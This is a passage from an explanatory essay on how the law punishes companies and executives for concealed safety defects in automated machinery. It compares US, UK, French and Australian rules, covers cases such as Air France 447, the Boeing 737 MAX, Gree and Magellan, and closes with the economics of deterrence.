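Congress created a similar American offence in November 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, had killed scores of people. *Criminal Penalties*, section 30170 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who breaks the general federal law against false statements in connection with NHTSA's reporting requirements. The person must have specifically intended to mislead the government about a safety defect that caused a death or serious injury. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, three times the usual maximum for a false statement to the government.

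This offence is much narrower than the British one. The manager who deleted the near miss would not be guilty of it, because nobody had been hurt, although he could still face an ordinary false-statement charge. Carelessness is not enough to commit the offence, and there is no nominated individual. The Justice Department can bring a case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks it to.

The law has a "safe harbor" for people who correct a false or missing report. It covers them only if they did not know, when they broke the law, that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, normally gives them 30 days to make the correction. Cruise filed its first written report on 3 October 2023, so an employee charged under section 30170 with leaving out the dragging would have had until 2 November to correct it.

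NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) reports that the agency had received no requests for this protection since issuing the first version of the rule in December 2000. Companies may rarely have anything to correct, but it seems more likely that few people fear a charge under this section. No conviction under it is publicly known. Prosecutors can use other laws that don't require a request from the Secretary, as they did when they charged Cruise with providing a false record.

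### Why selling a dangerous car is not itself a federal crime

The government enforces the safety standards and recall duties in the federal vehicle safety law of 1966 with civil penalties and court orders. While debating the law, the Senate rejected a proposal to add criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. An executive who knowingly keeps selling a car with a deadly defect can therefore expose the company to a large penalty without committing a federal crime, provided that nobody lies about or conceals what the company had to report.

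Prosecutors can sometimes use other laws. If a company tells buyers that a car is safe when its managers know otherwise, prosecutors can charge the managers with fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. But they must prove a scheme to cheat people out of money, and the car's danger is only part of the evidence. States can also prosecute for homicide. Indiana prosecuted Ford over deaths in a Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

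The gap has a reasonable justification. Every car has some known weakness, and its designers can nearly always name a change that would save a few lives at some cost. A jury in a civil case can weigh the risk against the cost after an accident and award damages. Prison is harder to justify when the engineer could not have known in advance where the jury would draw the line. This argument is much weaker when a company has already decided internally that its product has a lethal defect and sells it anyway.

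In 2000 Senator Arlen Specter introduced a bill to make the knowing and reckless introduction of a defective product into interstate commerce a crime. Congress instead passed section 30170, which covers the narrower offence of misleading the regulator. After General Motors admitted in 2014 that it had been slow to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, Senator Richard Blumenthal and others proposed the Hide No Harm Act. It would have allowed up to five years in prison for a corporate officer who knew of a serious danger and failed to report it to the government and warn the people at risk. That bill did not pass either. It was broader than section 30170 because it did not require the officer to have lied, but it would still have punished silence about the danger, not the decision to sell the product.

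### Household machines

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers products such as robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners, but not cars. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately, meaning within 24 hours, if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may normally take up to ten working days to investigate first.

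A knowing and wilful failure to report carries up to five years in prison. Directors, officers and agents who knowingly and wilfully authorise, order or carry out the violation can be guilty even if the company is not punished. Until 2008 the maximum was one year, and the Commission had to warn the offender before prosecutors could act. Two executives in the Gree dehumidifier case were convicted of failing to report under this Act.

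The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully sell a product that breaks a mandatory safety standard or is under a mandatory recall. A manager who does this with a robot lawnmower can go to prison, but if a manager sells a car that fails a federal standard, normally only the company is liable, and only for a civil penalty. This difference has no obvious safety justification.

### Guilt without knowledge

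The strictest American rule is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases about drugs and food. Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or below the required strength. Prosecutors charged both him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but the jury convicted only him.

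The Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that customers had no way to protect themselves from a bad drug, while the people running the business at least had a chance to find out about it. Pedestrians are in much the same position with a driverless car. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt should be personal and that Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

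*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about it. Inspectors returned a few months later and found more. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. If an executive raises evidence that he was powerless to prevent a violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not.

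Dotterweich received only a fine and probation, and Park paid only a $250 fine. But a first offence now carries up to a year in prison, and a repeat offence, or one with intent to defraud or mislead, carries up to three years. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives whose products had spread salmonella.

The Act also covers medical devices, so the doctrine can reach executives who make surgical robots or automatic insulin pumps. A device can be illegal because the factory broke the quality rules, even if the company made no false statements to the regulator, so the doctrine is an exception to the focus on concealment. The doctrine does not apply to cars, and Congress would have to change the vehicle safety law to extend it to them.

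### Australia's planned duty

Australia intends to make executives accountable for the safety of automated driving systems. The National Transport Commission, which advises the country's governments on transport law, has proposed that one company be responsible for each system and have a general duty to keep it safe, so far as reasonably practicable. The company's executives would have a personal duty of due diligence to make sure the company met that duty.

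Australia's law on heavy trucks already imposes this kind of duty on executives. They must keep informed about hazards, provide enough money and staff to deal with them, and make sure the company responds promptly to warnings. A reckless breach can lead to five years in prison. If the new law followed that model, the manager in the invented crash would have trouble explaining why a written warning about pedestrians went unanswered for eight months. Prosecutors would not need to show that he had lied, or that the regulator had asked him anything. He could defend himself by showing he took reasonable steps, such as having another team test the engineer's claim.

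This duty is still a proposal. The federal government consulted on the planned law in 2024, when it aimed to have the national framework in place in 2026. The sentences for executives will depend on the final legislation.

### Should the crime be the danger or the concealment?

One argument for punishing concealment is that a company knows far more about its driving system than the government does, so a regulator that receives false information may approve a vehicle it should have refused. Lying to the regulator also does the public no good, unlike a design choice that makes a car slightly more dangerous but much cheaper. And concealment is easier to define as an offence, since a manager can tell more easily whether he is deleting a test result than whether a braking algorithm is good enough.

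The Law Commissions added that companies would learn more from crashes if the law did not treat each one as a possible crime. They did not want to prosecute a manufacturer just because a human driver would have been prosecuted for the same manoeuvre. Of the 73 people and organisations that responded to their proposed offences, 49 agreed with them and only the developer Oxbotica rejected them outright. The British carmakers' trade body accepted that criminal offences might be needed, but only for extreme behaviour.

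The main argument for punishing the danger itself, and not only its concealment, is that a company can be honest and still reckless. If a company reports a serious weakness and an overstretched regulator approves the car anyway, nobody has committed an offence of concealment. Neither has a manager who ignores a warning that the regulator never asks about. A duty of due diligence covers both cases. It also avoids the odd result that a driver can go to prison for a moment's dangerous driving while a manager who knowingly left a dangerous fault in thousands of cars cannot. The drawback is uncertainty, because a jury would decide what was reasonable after seeing what went wrong. Britain, South Korea and Australia have accepted that uncertainty in their laws on workplace deaths.

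Concealment offences also suit some countries better than others. In Britain, a company will have to submit a detailed safety case before its vehicle can drive itself, so it will make many statements that could turn out to be false. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA learns about most problems later, so copying section 24 into American law would achieve less unless Congress also required safety cases, as the SELF DRIVE Act would. On balance, concealment is the better offence to start with, because it is easier to prove and harder to excuse. But it would not cover the manager in the invented crash, the kind of person most people would want the law to reach.

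Naming one responsible individual could let a company pay someone to take the risk for everyone else. The criminologist John Braithwaite found something similar when he interviewed drug-company executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984). Staff at some American companies spoke of a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who could expect to move sideways into a safer job after a period of faithful service.

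The British scheme gives some protection against companies nominating a scapegoat. The nominated individual must consent, and the Law Commissions expected the government to reject a safety case signed by someone too junior. Nominating someone else does not protect a senior manager who knew what was happening. The nominated individual's defence also gives her a reason to demand access to the test data, and if she refused to sign, the company would find it awkward to explain why to the regulator.

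These protections are weakest when the people above her have deliberately avoided finding anything out. A chief executive who sets an impossible launch date and never asks about the tests may be neglectful, but neglect is not enough for section 27. The Act also does not require the company to give the nominated individual the power to delay a launch, a budget for checking the data or a direct line to the board. The government could add these requirements in the regulations it has yet to write. Without them, a company could satisfy the Act by nominating someone with no authority, at least until something went wrong.

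## How have failures of other automated machinery been punished?

Prosecutors have dealt with deadly failures of aircraft, factory robots and household appliances for much longer than with those of self-driving cars. In the largest cases, only companies have paid penalties. Only two people in the cases below received prison sentences, both executives of a small firm that imported dehumidifiers. Three managers of a medical-device maker received home detention, and a jury acquitted the one Boeing employee whom prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX crashes.

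These are selected cases, and most are well known because a prosecutor acted. They leave out companies that nobody investigated and any accidents that were prevented because a manager feared punishment. They therefore show who gets punished and how slow the process is, but not whether punishment deters.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, according to the official investigation as summarized in Particle News' *Paris Court of Appeal Convicts Air France and Airbus*. The plane fell 38,000 feet in about three minutes, and all 228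 people on board died.

Elish used this crash as an example of a moral crumple zone. French courts have disagreed about whether the pilots' mistakes are grounds for clearing the companies. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but a higher court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported that the court found the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between those errors and the accident.

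On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. The court's summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus. The company knew of earlier incidents in which all three probes had failed, but did not add a cockpit message to tell crews within seconds what had gone wrong. It had not yet introduced its procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It rated the probe failure "major", when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the European regulator to order changes or ground the aircraft. It was also slow to warn airlines. Air France had not trained its pilots for this failure, and it made poor use of its crews' reports of repeated incidents in 2008 and 2009.

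The two courts differed mainly on causation. The appeal court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It found that the pilots' errors did not break the chain of causation, because the companies had left them without the information and training they needed to react correctly. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court also declared the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than a conviction required and fits poorly with its finding that their contribution was indirect.

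The earlier incidents show that the companies had notice of the problem, but the crews in those incidents kept control of their aircraft, so the defence could argue that this crew should have done the same. The appeal court's view is still more convincing, because a company whose machine leaves rare emergencies to people with no practice at handling them should expect some of those people to fail. In France, prosecutors could use the same reasoning against the maker of a level 3 car that returns control to its driver with little explanation.

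The reasoning is harder to use against an individual, because French law requires a more serious fault to convict a person who contributed indirectly to the harm. The findings against Airbus would not have been enough on their own to convict the engineer who chose the "major" rating.

The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum according to a table from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The maximum applies to each company, not to each passenger as some news reports said, so it would have been the same for one death as for 228. Together, the fines come to a little under €2,000 per victim. At its 2024 revenue of about €69 billion, Airbus takes in €225,000 in less than two minutes. In September 2026 a Paris court imposed the same fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair, whose plane had crashed in the Sahel in 2014 with 116 people on board, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported.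 Prosecutors had requested that amount, the most they could, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

The conviction may matter more to the companies than the fine. The Standard expected significant damage to their reputations, and the head of the victims' association said they could no longer hide behind "technological pride". The French pilots' union, SNPL, also welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

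Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, not facts. Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' request for acquittal at the first trial. There is no public record of a ruling yet, so the case is still open more than 17 years after the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

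The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two such sensors, so a false reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

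Boeing's MCAS flight-control software was involved in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021) explained that prosecutors alleged Boeing had withheld essential details of MCAS from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that evaluates pilot training, and had left them out of manuals. Many pilots did not know what the software could do.

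In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States for misleading the regulator, not for causing 346 deaths. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct in a deferred prosecution agreement filed the same day. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) broke down the payments, most of which went to airlines whose planes had been grounded.

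In May 2024 the US Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. After a change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In May 2025 it signed a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement, which Insurance Journal itemised, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

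| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | No fixed sum | $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

Fines make up about 13% of the combined total. Boeing spends the $455 million in the second deal internally, on work that a careful aircraft maker would have to do anyway.

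The department defended the second deal by citing "significant changes" at Boeing since the plea agreement and the risk that a jury would not convict, according to Fortune (2025). That risk was real, but Boeing had admitted the conduct in 2021, which should have made the case easier to win than most. O'Connor had earlier said that Boeing's offence might properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in American history. He granted the dismissal in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Fortune (2025) reported. He held that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

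Thirty-one families asked a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to revive the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* (2026). The court refused on 31 March 2026. The judges held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so challenging it was now pointless. They also found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families in a video call before signing the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. In May the court declined to rehear the appeals, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

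Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. But breaking the first agreement cost Boeing another $1.1 billion and did not lead to a conviction, so another company might reasonably doubt that prosecutors would follow through.

### A factory robot in Alabama

In June 2016, a sensor fault stopped an assembly line at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, owned by Ajin USA, a supplier to Hyundai and Kia. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker on the line, entered an enclosure full of robots with three co-workers to clear the fault. A machine restarted, and a robotic arm struck Elsea, who died of her injuries.

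Federal rules require employers to use a procedure called lockout/tagout, in which workers cut the power to a machine and lock it off so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. Ajin had a written procedure but had known for at least two years that its supervisors were not enforcing it effectively. According to the US Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered the enclosures without locking the power off at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing. Supervisors themselves entered without locking the power off twice.

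Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully violating the lockout rule. Although a worker had died, the crime was only a misdemeanour, as the Times Free Press noted. The company paid a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also spent three years on probation under an outside auditor, with weekly inspections and a way for staff to report dangers anonymously. According to Mahoning Matters' *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at Hyundai, Kia supplier facility*, a judge upheld most of the separate civil citations in 2023, more than six years after the death, and Ajin had to pay over $1.3 million more.

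There is no public record of charges against any supervisor. The federal crime applies to employers, so it is hard to use against shift supervisors. This is almost the reverse of the Uber case, in which prosecutors charged the worker and not the company that had supervised her badly. Part of the reason is that workplace law places the duty on the employer, while no equivalent federal law covered Uber's conduct towards people crossing the road.

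### The Boeing pilot a jury acquitted

Mark Forkner was the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot and dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The agency required only a short computer course. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty*. In 2021, prosecutors accused Forkner of trying to avoid that expense by concealing what MCAS could do.

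Boeing had expanded MCAS during development so that it could also act at low speeds. In 2016, after seeing it do so in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had basically lied to the regulators without knowing it. The message looked like strong evidence for the prosecutors, but it also supported the defence because it suggested that he hadn't known about the change until then. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes, and that the company and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*.

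Forkner originally faced six counts. Four, all for wire fraud, reached the jury, which acquitted him of them on 23 March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. The US Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* now carries a note of the acquittal above the original announcement. Flying reported that one juror called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Prosecutors charged no other Boeing employee.

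In 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy in which, according to the charge, two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA. A jury then heard the case against one of them and did not find that he had intended to deceive anyone. As with Cruise, the company had less to lose from an admission than an individual facing prison would. The verdict does not clear everyone at Boeing, since the engineers and managers who expanded MCAS never stood trial. But it does show how hard it is to hold one employee responsible for a large company's failure when different people each knew part of what happened.

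### Two executives in prison over dehumidifiers

Gree USA, based in California, imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent group. A dehumidifier is much simpler than a robot, but people leave it running unattended and rely on its maker for safety. According to a statement of facts in the agreement that Gree (2021) made with prosecutors, the firm's chief executive, Charley Loh, saw a video of one burning on 26 July 2012 and sent it to a manager at Gree's Hong Kong company the same day. By September, Loh and the chief administrative officer, Simon Chu, had received several reports of fires and knew that the law required them to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately.

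They did not do so for at least six months. In the first four months of 2013 they sold another 285,596 defective dehumidifiers to American retailers, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). The recalls that began later that year eventually covered more than two million machines. Owners linked the machines to over 450 fires, and four deaths may also be connected to them.

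Prosecutors indicted Loh and Chu in March 2019, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025). In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report the defect and conspiring to defraud the Commission. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh, 67, to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu, 70, to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. The US Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* describes the case as the first of its kind. Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit. There is no public record of a decision.

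The same jury acquitted Loh and Chu of wire fraud, as Forkner's jury had acquitted him. To prove a failure to report, prosecutors had to show only that the executives knew about the danger and their duty to report it and deliberately kept quiet, not that they had schemed to cheat anyone out of money. Without that narrower offence, Loh and Chu might have been convicted only of conspiracy, or of nothing. The size of the business also mattered, because Loh and Chu were part-owners who had seen the complaints and test results themselves and could not plausibly blame a colleague for keeping them uninformed.

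Their lawyers blamed the parent company. Loh's lawyer told the court that Gree's Chinese management had pressed him to delay the recall, and complained of a "two-tiered" system in which the parent got a deal and its American staff got prison. The parent and its Hong Kong company had entered a deferred prosecution agreement with a $91 million penalty, toward which prosecutors credited $15.45 million in earlier civil penalties. The American subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine as part of the same settlement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China. This explains the unequal treatment but doesn't make it fair, and the same problem could arise with driving systems developed abroad.

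Fischer refused both the sentence of up to ten years sought by prosecutors and the probation requested by the defence. The prosecutor argued that a small agency could not check every company, so a severe sentence was needed to deter the rest. Fischer thought executives would hear about the case from their lawyers anyway and learn that they could face more than a fine. Arnold & Porter (2025), like Cooley, did publish a warning to clients within days, but it is unknown whether any client then reported a defect sooner.

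The next criminal case of this kind ended without anyone going to prison. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, sold more than 33,000 air conditioners linked to over 40 fires and the death of a woman in 2016. In 2010 it had told the Commission about two fires when it knew of at least 16. In April 2026 a court ordered it to pay an $8 million criminal fine and about $396,000 to victims. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) puts the total cost at over $24 million, including a $16 million civil penalty. But the government had suspended all but $100,000 of that civil penalty because the company could not afford it, as Arnold & Porter (2025) reported. The company has since closed, and a large fine has little effect on a firm with no money and no future business.

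### A medical device that gave false results

Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, made LeadCare machines, which automatically measure lead in a patient's blood. In 2013 the company discovered that the machines could give falsely low readings for blood drawn from a vein. A doctor who trusted such a reading might leave a child in a home with lead paint.

Magellan put its LeadCare Ultra on sale later that year without telling customers or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the fault. Customers found it themselves in August 2014. The company then advised them to wait 24 hours before running each test, but did not tell the FDA about the problem until April 2015. Magellan's tests had also found the fault in the LeadCare II, a more widely used model, but the company did not report this until November 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced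 for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*. Prosecutors said two executives had feared the news would endanger a possible sale of the company (Fortune, 2023). Meridian Bioscience bought Magellan for $66 million in 2016, before the company disclosed the LeadCare II fault.

In 2024 Magellan pleaded guilty to selling misbranded devices. It had to pay a $21.8 million fine, forfeit $10.9 million and set aside at least $9.3 million for patients. Meridian had bought Magellan eight years earlier, so it bore much of the cost. The former shareholders had sold at a price that did not reflect the concealed fault. Punishing a company years later can miss the people who profited, because they may no longer own it.

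Prosecutors could still charge the former managers, and three of them pleaded guilty in March 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* sets out their sentences.

| Former role | Offence admitted | Maximum prison term per count | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Amy Winslow | Selling misbranded devices | 3 years | 1 year of home detention, $10,000 fine |
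| Chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia | Selling misbranded devices (two counts) | 3 years | 9 months of home detention, $20,000 fine |
| Head of quality and regulation, Reba Daoust | False statements | 5 years | 1 year of probation, including 6 months of home detention, $600 fine |

In *United States v. Winslow*, Johnson treats these prosecutions as applying the responsible corporate officer doctrine. But prosecutors charged felonies and alleged that the managers had knowingly misled customers and the FDA, so the cases are a poor test of a doctrine that does not require knowledge of the violation.

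Loh and Chu hid a comparable danger for less time than the Magellan managers did, but received far harsher sentences. They went to trial, whereas the managers pleaded guilty, which usually brings a lower sentence. A burnt house is also easier to show a judge than the effect of a false lead reading on a child. Two cases before two judges are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

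### How long it took, and how much it cost

| Case | Harm | Automated function | Who faced charges | Sanction | Years from harm to outcome | Fine relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 228 deaths | Autopilot that disconnected | Airbus and Air France | €225,000 each, under appeal | 17 | Airbus 0.0003%, Air France's parent group 0.0007% |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | MCAS | Boeing | Two fines of $243.6 million, no conviction | 2 to the first deal, 7 to the dismissal | About 0.4% each time |
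| Boeing 737 MAX | The same deaths | MCAS | Mark Forkner | None (acquitted) | 3 | Not applicable |
| Ajin USA | 1 death | Factory robot | The company | $500,000 fine, $1 million restitution | 4 | Revenue not public; about $700 per worker at the plant |
| Magellan | Thousands of false test results | Blood analyser | The company and three managers | $21.8 million fine; home detention | 11 for the company, 12 for the managers | Revenue not public; a third of the firm's 2016 sale price |
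| Gree | Over 450 fires, possibly four deaths | Dehumidifier running unattended | Three companies and two executives | $91 million penalty; 38 and 40 months in prison | 9 for the companies, 13 for the executives | About 0.3% of the parent's revenue |

The percentages use each company's annual revenue around the time of the penalty. The count for Magellan starts when the Ultra went on sale in 2013, and the count for Gree starts with the video in 2012.

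Airbus, Air France, Boeing and Gree's parent were each fined less than half a percent of a year's revenue. Magellan, a small company, received the largest fine relative to its size. The convicted executives also came from small companies, where the person in charge was close enough to the defect to know about it. At Boeing and Airbus, the relevant knowledge was spread across engineers, test pilots and certification staff. A large robotaxi company looks more like Boeing than Gree USA in this respect. The manager in the invented taxi crash would be an exception, because the engineer sent the warning directly to him in writing.

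Even when prosecutors eventually win convictions, the delays can be long. Texas police arrested Michael Butler 12 days after his Tesla hit the house in Katy, but prosecutors took nearly seven years from the first video of a burning dehumidifier to indict Loh and Chu, and a court took six more to sentence them. The recall had started about 12 years before the sentencing, so prison came too late to stop them from selling those machines. If their sentences make anyone safer, it will mostly be by deterring executives at other companies.

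## Why might prison deter where fines do not, and why might it not?

Jailing the two Gree executives could make other companies safer only if the threat of prison changes what managers do. In theory it can, because a fine cannot take more than a manager owns, and his employer may pay it for him. The opposing theory is that a company will control its own staff if it pays for all the harm it causes, and that courts convict individuals too rarely for prison to worry managers much. The assumptions behind each argument fit some safety failures better than others.

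### The expected punishment

Most of this theory goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. In the simplest version of the theory, punishment deters a breach when the expected punishment exceeds the gain:

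chance of punishment × size of punishment > gain from the breach

Suppose that delaying a repair saves a carmaker $50 million, after subtracting any damages it expects to pay, and that the authorities punish one such delay in ten. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the delay, because the company has only a one-in-ten chance of paying it. If the law caps the fine at $100 million, the expected fine is only $10 million, and the company gains $40 million on average by waiting. To deter delays with that cap, the authorities would have to punish more than half of them. With the actual American cap of about $139 million, they would have to punish about 36%.

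Becker did not want the law to prevent every breach. He thought the fine should depend on the harm and the cost of enforcement, not on the offender's gain. If delaying the $50 million repair would cause $20 million of harm, the repair costs more than it is worth, and he would let the company wait. If the delay would cause $80 million of harm, a one-in-ten chance of an $800 million fine would make the company do the repair. Regulators make similar calculations when they decide which safety equipment to require, though this may sound callous when the harm includes deaths.

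Suppose a manager who owns $5 million will receive a $1 million bonus if he delays the repair, and his chance of punishment is also 10%. To deter him, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, which he cannot pay. A fine that took everything he owned would cost him $500,000 on average, half of the bonus. If he considered a year in prison as bad as losing $2.5 million, a sentence of slightly more than two years on top of that fine would make up the difference. Becker measured the cost of prison to an offender in this way, by adding lost earnings to the value the person places on freedom. The same sentence therefore usually costs a well-paid executive more than it costs most people.

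The result depends heavily on the chance of conviction. If that chance were 2% instead of 10%, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $50 million. That would take an 18-year sentence on top of the fine, which no court is likely to impose for a delayed repair.

### When the company cannot pay enough

Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it adds no further deterrence. The law professor John Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). In his example, a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to offset the gain, which is more than the company has.

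General Motors could pay much larger fines than the law allows, so the legal cap protects it more than any lack of money does. A start-up, or a subsidiary with few assets of its own, is more likely to be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) argued that prison may be a second-best option when a person's limited wealth or a legal limit keeps fines too low. If the legal limit is the obstacle, though, the legislature could raise it instead.

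Large fines also hurt people who had no part in the offence. Shareholders and creditors lose money, workers may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices. Coffee thought this was one reason judges imposed small fines. After a price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, courts fined the companies an average of $16,550 each.

Coffee's solution was an "equity fine". The company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, which could sell them. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and the company would keep the cash it needed to pay its staff. The fine could also be much larger than a cash fine, since a company's shares are usually worth far more than the cash it holds. Coffee (2021) still supported the idea, and said that cash fines now seemed mainly to make share prices rise. An equity fine would remove part of the argument for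 prison, but it would barely affect a manager who had already sold his shares and left.

### When the manager's interests differ from the company's

The formula treats a company as a single person who weighs gains against losses, but a manager makes the decision, and a choice that is bad for the company may be good for him. In Coffee's example, a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high to attract the company. If obeying the law gives a middle manager a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target, he may commit the crime anyway, because the company's conviction would hurt him only indirectly.

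Coffee thought individuals would often be easier to deter than companies. A manager usually receives only a small part of what the company gains ($1 million out of $50 million in the example above), so a smaller punishment can outweigh his share. The threat of prison also isn't limited by how much he can pay.

An executive may leave the company before anything goes wrong, so that a fine on it no longer affects him. Prosecutors can still charge him, but a distant threat deters less. Someone who discounts the future by 10% a year would treat a punishment 13 years away, about as long as the Gree case took, as less than a third as severe as an immediate one.

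Employers can also protect managers from fines. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's fines and legal costs if he acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think his conduct was criminal. Many companies also buy liability insurance for their directors and officers, which typically pays for their lawyers unless a court finally decides that they acted dishonestly. If the company repaid all of the manager's $5 million fine, his expected loss would fall from $500,000 to zero. Nobody can serve a prison sentence for him, but the company can pay him in advance for taking the risk, as the drug company did with its "vice-president responsible for going to jail".

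### Can prison add anything if the company already pays?

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) concluded in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state may need to punish employees if their company cannot punish them severely enough, even when the company already has to pay for all the harm they cause.

In their example, a careless worker has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000, but it requires effort that he values at $2,000. He will take the job and be careful only if his average pay, minus that $2,000, is at least $30,000. The most the company can do after an accident is withhold his wages.

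| | Company can only withhold wages | State also fines the worker $100,000 after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Wage that would attract a careful worker | $32,323 | $33,333 |
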